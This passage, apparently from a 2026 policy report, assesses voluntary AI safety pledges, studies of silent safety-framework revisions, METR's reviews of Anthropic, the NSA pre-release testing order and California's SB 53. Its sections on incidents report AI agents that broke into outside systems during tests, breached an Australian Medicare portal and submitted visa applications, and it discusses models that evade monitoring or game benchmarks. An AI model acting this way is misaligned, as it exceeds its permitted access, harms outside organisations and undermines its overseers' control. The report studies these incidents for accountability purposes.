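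- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body also assesses whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and the auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

Protecting weights from theft, which was part of the 2023 pledges, does not appear in Mascellino's account of the four.

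The accord created no legal duty and originally had no timetable. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that the accord was only a start, while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Sacks's reading weakens the threat of a law, which is one of the few pressures on companies to keep a pledge.

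Dates for the pledges came on December 3, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
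| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 pledges were. In January a reporter can ask Meta whether it has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor saw anything important, and the companies have set no deadline for finishing the audits. They also agreed only to "aim to" hold the board meeting, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to apply, which is a slightly odd order.

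### The case for pledges

The most obvious advantage of a pledge is speed. Companies agreed on the accord in a week, which few legislatures could have done. Speed matters because AI capabilities change quickly. Given the progress in the British hacking tests between April and December 2026, a bill drafted in the spring could have been out of date before legislators voted on it. But companies may still be slow to act after they sign. The accord's first deadline fell three months after the signing and mostly requires companies to appoint people and announce plans.

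Pledges are also flexible. Wang and colleagues note that companies can try different ways of meeting the same commitment, concentrate on aims other than avoiding lawsuits, and use one approach in countries with different legal systems. This flexibility is most valuable where nobody yet knows the right method. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. A law that required a particular test could commit companies to a bad one.

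The argument from expertise is that companies understand their own models better than any regulator does, because they see the training data, the failed experiments and how their staff use a model before release. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

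Critics reply that expertise helps the public only if the experts use it as promised, and nobody had the job of checking the 2023 pledges. Wang and colleagues add that a pledge can do some harm if it makes a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Even a well-meaning company may struggle to keep a promise that depends on suppliers or competitors who have not made the same promise.

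The accord partly addresses this objection. It provides for auditors and board committees, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a government working group on it. However, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, and none of the four commitments Mascellino describes requires the company to publish the findings. Standards for such audits are still at an early stage. Cotra worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute.

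### What signatories disclosed about the 2023 pledges

In the most thorough study of the 2023 pledges, Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the same companies behave today.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the pledge. Three covered weight security: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could reach the weights. A company earned a point if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described, and otherwise got zero. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

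The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators, though it had signed a year later than the others. On model weight security, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% for this commitment, but the individual scores average 17%.) No company earned all three points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect insider threats.

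A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company had done nothing. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A security team has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves, and a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights hardly applied to them.

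A score of zero is stronger evidence of inaction when a company that had kept the promise would have wanted people to know. Companies must publicize rewards for reporting flaws to get any reports, so the eight companies that scored zero on that commitment, where the average was 34%, probably did not act on it. The zeros on weight security are weaker evidence because companies have reason to keep security details secret. Secrecy does not fully excuse those zeros, though, since for each of the three indicators at least one company published something.

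High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, the highest of the eight pledges, but half of them got full scores because they made no models that generate either. All 16 earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same US government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let it test their models.

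It is even harder to know whether the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the pledges better. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. In the compliance condition, the direct benefit B already covered the cost of reporting, so the companies would probably have done it without a pledge.

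### How companies rewrote their safety frameworks

A one-time score cannot show whether a company has changed its promises. Zhu collected the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The commitments ranged from a firm "must" to a tentative "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would happen as a result.

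Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that such a reader would miss. It has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

- M is the number of material changes.
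- S is the number that the company's account does not identify at all.
- P is the number that it identifies only partly, for example by naming the general subject without explaining how the commitment changed.

Companies published an account for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 30%, and adding the partly announced ones gives a strict rate of 64%. The companies properly disclosed only the remaining 140 changes, or 36%.

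Some of the changes were important. Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. It removed the doubling and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside research and government access. It replaced that commitment with a clause that left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and did not mention this in its twelve-item changelog.

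The four remaining pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of its revisions. Zhu leaves these pairs out of both rates. If xAI's 88 material changes were counted as silent, the strict rate would rise from 64% to 71% and the lenient rate would rise to 43%.

The rates also exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu examined one of these as a check, and its redline marked all five material changes. A redline takes almost no effort to produce, so publishing one may be the easiest way to improve any pledge. But Anthropic did not publish one for its largest rewrite, from version 2.2 to version 3.0. That revision contained 86 material changes, 58 of which counted as silent under the strict measure. One removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

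Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) loosened them, meaning that they weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, which this figure leaves out, so the frameworks did not necessarily become weaker overall. With the additions included, the loosened share is 48%. Zhu counted a change as weakening even if it loosened a commitment in one way and tightened it in another, and excluding those mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%. Some loosening may be sensible, for instance when a test has become obsolete.

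More worryingly, companies were less open about changes that weakened their pledges. On the strict measure, they left 70% of these changes unannounced, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened pledges. Zhu does not conclude that anyone was hiding the weaker terms, since the people who write changelogs may just prefer to describe new features.

In this study, a version of Anthropic's Claude first coded all 710 rows. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Claude models also did the later checks, and no human except Zhu coded any rows. The checks show that similar models apply the same instructions in similar ways, which is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people. Claude also assessed Anthropic's own documents, which is another reason to want a human check, though nothing in the results points to favouritism.

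The lenient figure of 30% is more reliable than the strict figure of 64%. Two other Claude models repeated the coding on a sample and matched the study's final codes 94% of the time on whether a change was silent or at least partly announced. Agreement fell to 76% when they also had to separate partial announcements from clear ones, a distinction the strict rate depends on. Even so, the two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against 58% from the final codes, so a different coder would probably change the 64% by only a few points.

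Zhu's results concern what companies promised and are not direct evidence of what they did, since a company can weaken a commitment and keep testing as before. But the results do mean that when a company reports full compliance with its framework, that framework may require less than it did when first published.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Checking whether a company's practices match its documents requires inside access. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI models, has done some of this checking at Anthropic, which issues periodic reports on the risks from its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the misbehaviour it had considered.

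In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

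They also compared what Anthropic told the public with what it knew. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they believed its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A study that relies on published documents, like that of Wang and colleagues, could not have found this.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they too depended on the company's description of its practices. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A veto right can still distort the public record, because readers may never hear of a review a company has blocked.

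METR had better terms for its next review, which covered the risk that AI automates research and development. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data for the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could still redact confidential material, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing information. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July 15.

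The word "plausible" shows that METR could not say definitely whether a model had crossed the threshold, even though it had far more access than any member of the public. The wording of a threshold therefore matters as much as access, and a company makes outside review harder when it drops a number from its threshold, as Google DeepMind did. Thresholds can also change between reviews. Anthropic's August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since its previous report.

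METR had been more critical of the February report, concluding in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had given METR the access it needed to make this criticism, which companies can avoid by admitting no reviewers.

### How long companies took to disclose intrusions

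The intrusions of 2026 tested companies' openness more than their routine reports did. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet.

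That scan missed a fourth case. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on September 9, 2026, that the intrusion had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company discovered it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Preparing for an outside review thus exposed an intrusion that Anthropic had overlooked for about seven months, which is one of the better arguments for such reviews, even if the reviewer finds nothing.

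An intrusion can also become public because someone other than the developer reports it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to an incident that AISI disclosed on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests.

The Australian case caused the most anger. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

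Such delays include the time a company takes to discover an intrusion, which reflects how well it monitors its agents, and the time it then takes to notify people, which reflects how willing it is to tell them. Anthropic's January case was overwhelmingly a failure of monitoring, since the company published its account within weeks of finding the intrusion. The three months in the Medicare case could include both kinds of delay, so they do not show how long OpenAI knew before it told anyone. The distinction matters less to the victim, which cannot check its records or fix the vulnerability until it hears about the intrusion.

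None of this clearly broke a pledge. The companies that made pledges in 2023 had promised to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but they set no deadline and accepted no specific duty to notify a victim. The accord's four commitments require companies to find and fix problems, and the people who find them report to the board. A company could wait three months to tell a foreign government about a breach and still have kept its pledges.

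Cotra notes that, by their own accounts, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to improve safety after the incidents. No pledge required them to do this. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the relevant expertise but did not act on it in time.

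The US government responded by demanding faster reports. In October, after a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model being tested had submitted visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force told companies to report and immediately fix any such behaviour (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But they discussed no new laws or rules at the task force's first official meeting on October 15, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. One of the leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. Pipeline operators, by comparison, have been legally required since 2021 to report within a fixed number of hours.

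## Government testing before release under the June 2026 order

Under their pledges, AI companies mostly test their own models and choose their own auditors. The order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, created a voluntary programme for government testers to examine a model before customers get it. The programme covers only cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The government has kept much of the programme secret.

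### A model's path through the order

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack, and choose the level at which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it reaches that level. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, decides after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.
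3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model next and use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30-day window comes before trusted partners get the model, and the order does not specify how long they have it before public release. A developer that gave the government a covered model on March 1 could therefore give it to partners by March 31 and release it to the public in April or June. News reports often describe the window as 30 days before public release, which makes the process sound shorter than it may be.

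The order sets no pass mark and no procedure for handling a model that does badly. Testers can tell the developer what they found, but officials are required to share their assessments only "as appropriate". The developer then decides how to respond to the findings.

The partner stage gives defenders a head start, which Chismon's argument about attackers and automation would support. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might receive covered models. But the order gives no criteria for choosing partners, and a security company that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals could use it to win their customers. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that the result might be a tiered system with preferential access for some companies.

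### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The order also told the Treasury to work with the NSA, the national cyber director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. AI companies and infrastructure operators can choose to join. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate who scans which software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help get the most urgent patches out first. Without coordination, two companies might use their models to scan the same program and send its maintainers the same 200 reports, while nobody scanned the software that runs a water plant.

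In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal 2027 money for the clearinghouse. It also warned that attackers could target federal systems holding sensitive model details and threat data. A list of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be especially useful to them. Companies also face a legal risk because a court could later make them hand over what they had shared. Ropes & Gray noted that a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information may offer some protection, but only for information it covers.

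### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

Trump was due to sign a nearly identical order on May 21 but pulled out hours before the ceremony. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against it by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks. Trump said afterwards that he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve new medicines before companies can sell them, but the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing.

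The draft allowed the government access to a model for up to 90 days before trusted partners received it, though some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The signed order shortened this window. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the only other notable change was that the signed order added the Commerce Secretary to the officials to be consulted. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry.

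Testers lose less from a shorter window if they have already built their tests. On AISI's hardest network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so testers could complete about 20 runs one after another in 14 days, and many more in parallel. Building that network took five months, so even 90 days would be too short to create a comparable test from scratch. The extra weeks would be most useful for following up a surprising result, trying to get around the model's safeguards, or checking that a developer's fix works. The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer could offer only five.

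### The Commerce Department's testing centre

US government testing of frontier models began well before the June order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, then under an earlier name, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* says CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

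On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities and after release, and experts from other agencies can take part.

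These agreements are broader than the June order because they cover national security risks in general, but they are no more transparent. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that some frontier companies had no agreement.

The May announcement described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the order gave the decision about covered models to the director of the NSA and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department. The argument for this choice is mostly about skill. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to attack-test the top models. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative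 Lori Trahan, who wants AI oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

On June 26 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that even CAISI, the civilian centre, had been told to stop publishing its test findings (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). If the reports are right, Americans may now learn more about their own companies' models from the British institute than from their government.

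### The unpublished framework

The order gave agencies until August 1 to turn its outline into a working framework. The White House said on August 3 that it had met the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others the next day. That evening, Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the document.

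Press reports give some details of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the framework is unclassified but its benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Constantin also reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but sources for Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the companies had not seen details before the briefing. Both accounts could be true if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

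Open-weight models were exempt in August, but officials told companies that they might include them later (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds because a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, but it matters less while open models remain months behind the frontier.

The government has not published a list of participants. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference on August 27, "We want access to all the models", but did not say which companies had agreed to give it (Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026)). Smaller developers can hardly volunteer for a process whose terms they have not seen. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not take part for this reason.

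### Releases that changed

The best-documented interventions happened in June, before the framework existed. On June 12 the administration issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Because the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, the company disabled both models for every customer. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and reported finding no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

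That directive was binding, whereas OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol in response to a government request. On June 26, OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners approved by the administration (O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). Chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal (2026), *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It released the model more widely in July. Hours after OpenAI announced the June limits, Anthropic said that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cyber model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic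 limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

Later cases are much harder to assess. VandeHei wrote in December that the NSA occasionally slows the release of models and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several", but he did not name them or say how long any delay lasted. Some may be the June cases, and a company may have wanted to delay its release anyway. But if his account is right, the reviews have affected releases more than the public record shows.

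### Secrecy and the NSA's double role

The security case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. A developer that knew the tests could train its model to score just below the threshold. A foreign government could learn which kinds of attack American testers worry about, and perhaps which kinds they had missed. Tests also become less useful once their contents circulate online, because later models learn the answers in training. These reasons are largely inferred, because the White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private.

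These arguments do little to justify withholding the framework, which is not classified. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish it. The signatories ranged from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to know the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation. They argued that sharing it with only the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it while drafting its own rules.

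The coalition's argument is stronger. Hackers would gain nothing from a page explaining how to apply, how long a review takes and who may handle the model. AISI reports how many runs a model completed, the test conditions and the mistakes in the setup, without revealing the network's design. American officials could probably publish results the same way while keeping the tests secret.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. Making the framework public would not resolve this objection. The objection slightly understates the role of other agencies, since several of them develop the benchmark and the director must consult some of them before deciding, although none has a veto.

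A threshold set too low would delay harmless models, and a benchmark that left out an important skill would let a dangerous one through. A developer or an academic might notice such mistakes if the test were public, but if it were secret, the first sign of a problem could be an attack.

The Federation suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, should act as outside assessors, while government agencies still make the final decision. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA, whose work they would be checking. Adding an assessor would also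 take time, though the Federation considers the delay manageable. Even an imperfect second opinion would be an improvement, and the centres could give one without making anything public.

### How voluntary the programme is

Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new AI models. A company that refuses to take part therefore breaks no rule in the order. This limit applies only to that section, and the order leaves officials' powers under other laws, including export controls, intact. A company could not sue to enforce the limit, because the order creates no legal rights against the government.

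Critics disagree about whether the programme is too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans (Lennett). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" (Semafor). Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, made the narrower point that a developer can decline to hand over its model but can neither see nor contest the benchmark the NSA uses to decide whether the model is "covered" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Koopman is right about the label, but the label alone doesn't require the developer to do anything. The NSA can't run its tests on an unreleased model until someone gives it access.

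The testing programme is compulsory in practice if a company expects to lose more by refusing than by taking part. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argues that this depends on whether Congress ties the reviews to federal contracts or export approvals. Events in June suggest that the administration can apply similar pressure without Congress. Two days before OpenAI limited Sol, Altman had spoken about the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department's export controls were then keeping Anthropic's best models offline. OpenAI then accepted a process it publicly disliked, for a model it considered below its own risk threshold.

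This is suggestive but not proof. Lutnick may not have made any threat, and OpenAI also gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about what Sol could do when combined with other tools.

Pressure to take part could also build more slowly. Ropes & Gray expects that if most large developers take part, the review may become a standard of care, meaning the level of caution expected of a responsible company. A developer that stayed out might then have to explain why to customers, or to a court after an accident.

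If a large developer refused testing, released a covered model anyway and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence that the programme isn't compulsory. No such case is public, nor is any case of the government punishing a refusal. The programme already looks close to compulsory for a large American company with a closed model, foreign customers and hopes of federal contracts. Developers of open-weight models have more freedom while their exemption lasts. Foreign developers may have reason to refuse whatever the pressure, because their own governments might object to an American spy agency examining their models.

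### The request to pause cryptography research

In December 2026 the press reported that the NSA had asked for a halt to a line of research on weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secure. The reported request fell well outside the June order, which deals with access to models before release. Holding back a model would not contain the discovery of such a weakness, because anyone who obtained a researcher's notes could use it.

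VandeHei reports that, in private conversations that began in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research, and to limit any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

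In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) neither confirmed nor denied the request and announced no pause. They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They defended the research because early discovery gives defenders time to act and, as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued, slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics, in the first half of 2027, several years earlier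 than planned.

VandeHei wrote that the administration had asked companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. On December 8, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed at least part of the reports about this request.

If the request was real, the companies publicly cooperated on secrecy and disclosure but rejected the argument for stopping. This is roughly what the compliance condition predicts when there is no penalty. Guarding the findings required little sacrifice and protected them from the disgrace of leaking a way to break encryption. Stopping the research would have hurt them more, since a competitor might have continued and they would have known less about what their own models could do. A private pause is still possible, though, and a company that expects the NSA to review its next model has some reason to oblige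 the agency.

A binding order would have had to define the forbidden research. A broad ban on looking for weaknesses would also have stopped researchers from testing the post-quantum methods that everyone is supposed to adopt. The NSA could make an informal request without defining the research, and could withdraw or change the request within a day. It could also do so without leaving a public record, which is why outsiders still cannot establish exactly what it asked for.

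## State laws that bind companies to their own safety plans

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. No federal law requires either. California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Each company still writes its own framework, as it would under the Seoul commitments, but the state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its framework.

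### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

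Revenue and computing power are fairly easy to verify, but neither measures danger. A model trained with less computing power than the threshold is exempt even if it is very good at hacking. The revenue test also lags behind fast-growing companies. A company whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2025 to $4 billion in 2026 would not count as large until January 2027. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

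Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish a short report with each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the clause on fines covers only large developers, so the state could not use it against a smaller one that concealed an incident.

### What SB 53 requires

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks from using models inside the company. The developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, which should make unannounced changes less common.

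The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. It would apparently exclude an attack on a chain of hospitals in which a criminal gang closely directed the model.

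When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state can learn about models that have not been released to the public.

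Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An event counts as a critical safety incident if:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
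- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour.

The theft of a frontier model's weights is thus not reportable on its own. The thief could copy the weights many times before anyone is hurt. The 15-day reporting period also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. The law exempts the reports from California's public records act, so the public does not see them. Lawmakers and the governor will get an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

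SB 53 relies partly on employees to reveal what companies leave out. A developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

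These protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law but may not protect those who report dangers that break no law.

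The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a clause-by-clause summary, worried that companies would talk less about catastrophic risk to avoid breaking this rule. The required frameworks and release reports limit the problem, but a company can still avoid the subject in interviews and blog posts.

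### A legal duty without a safety level

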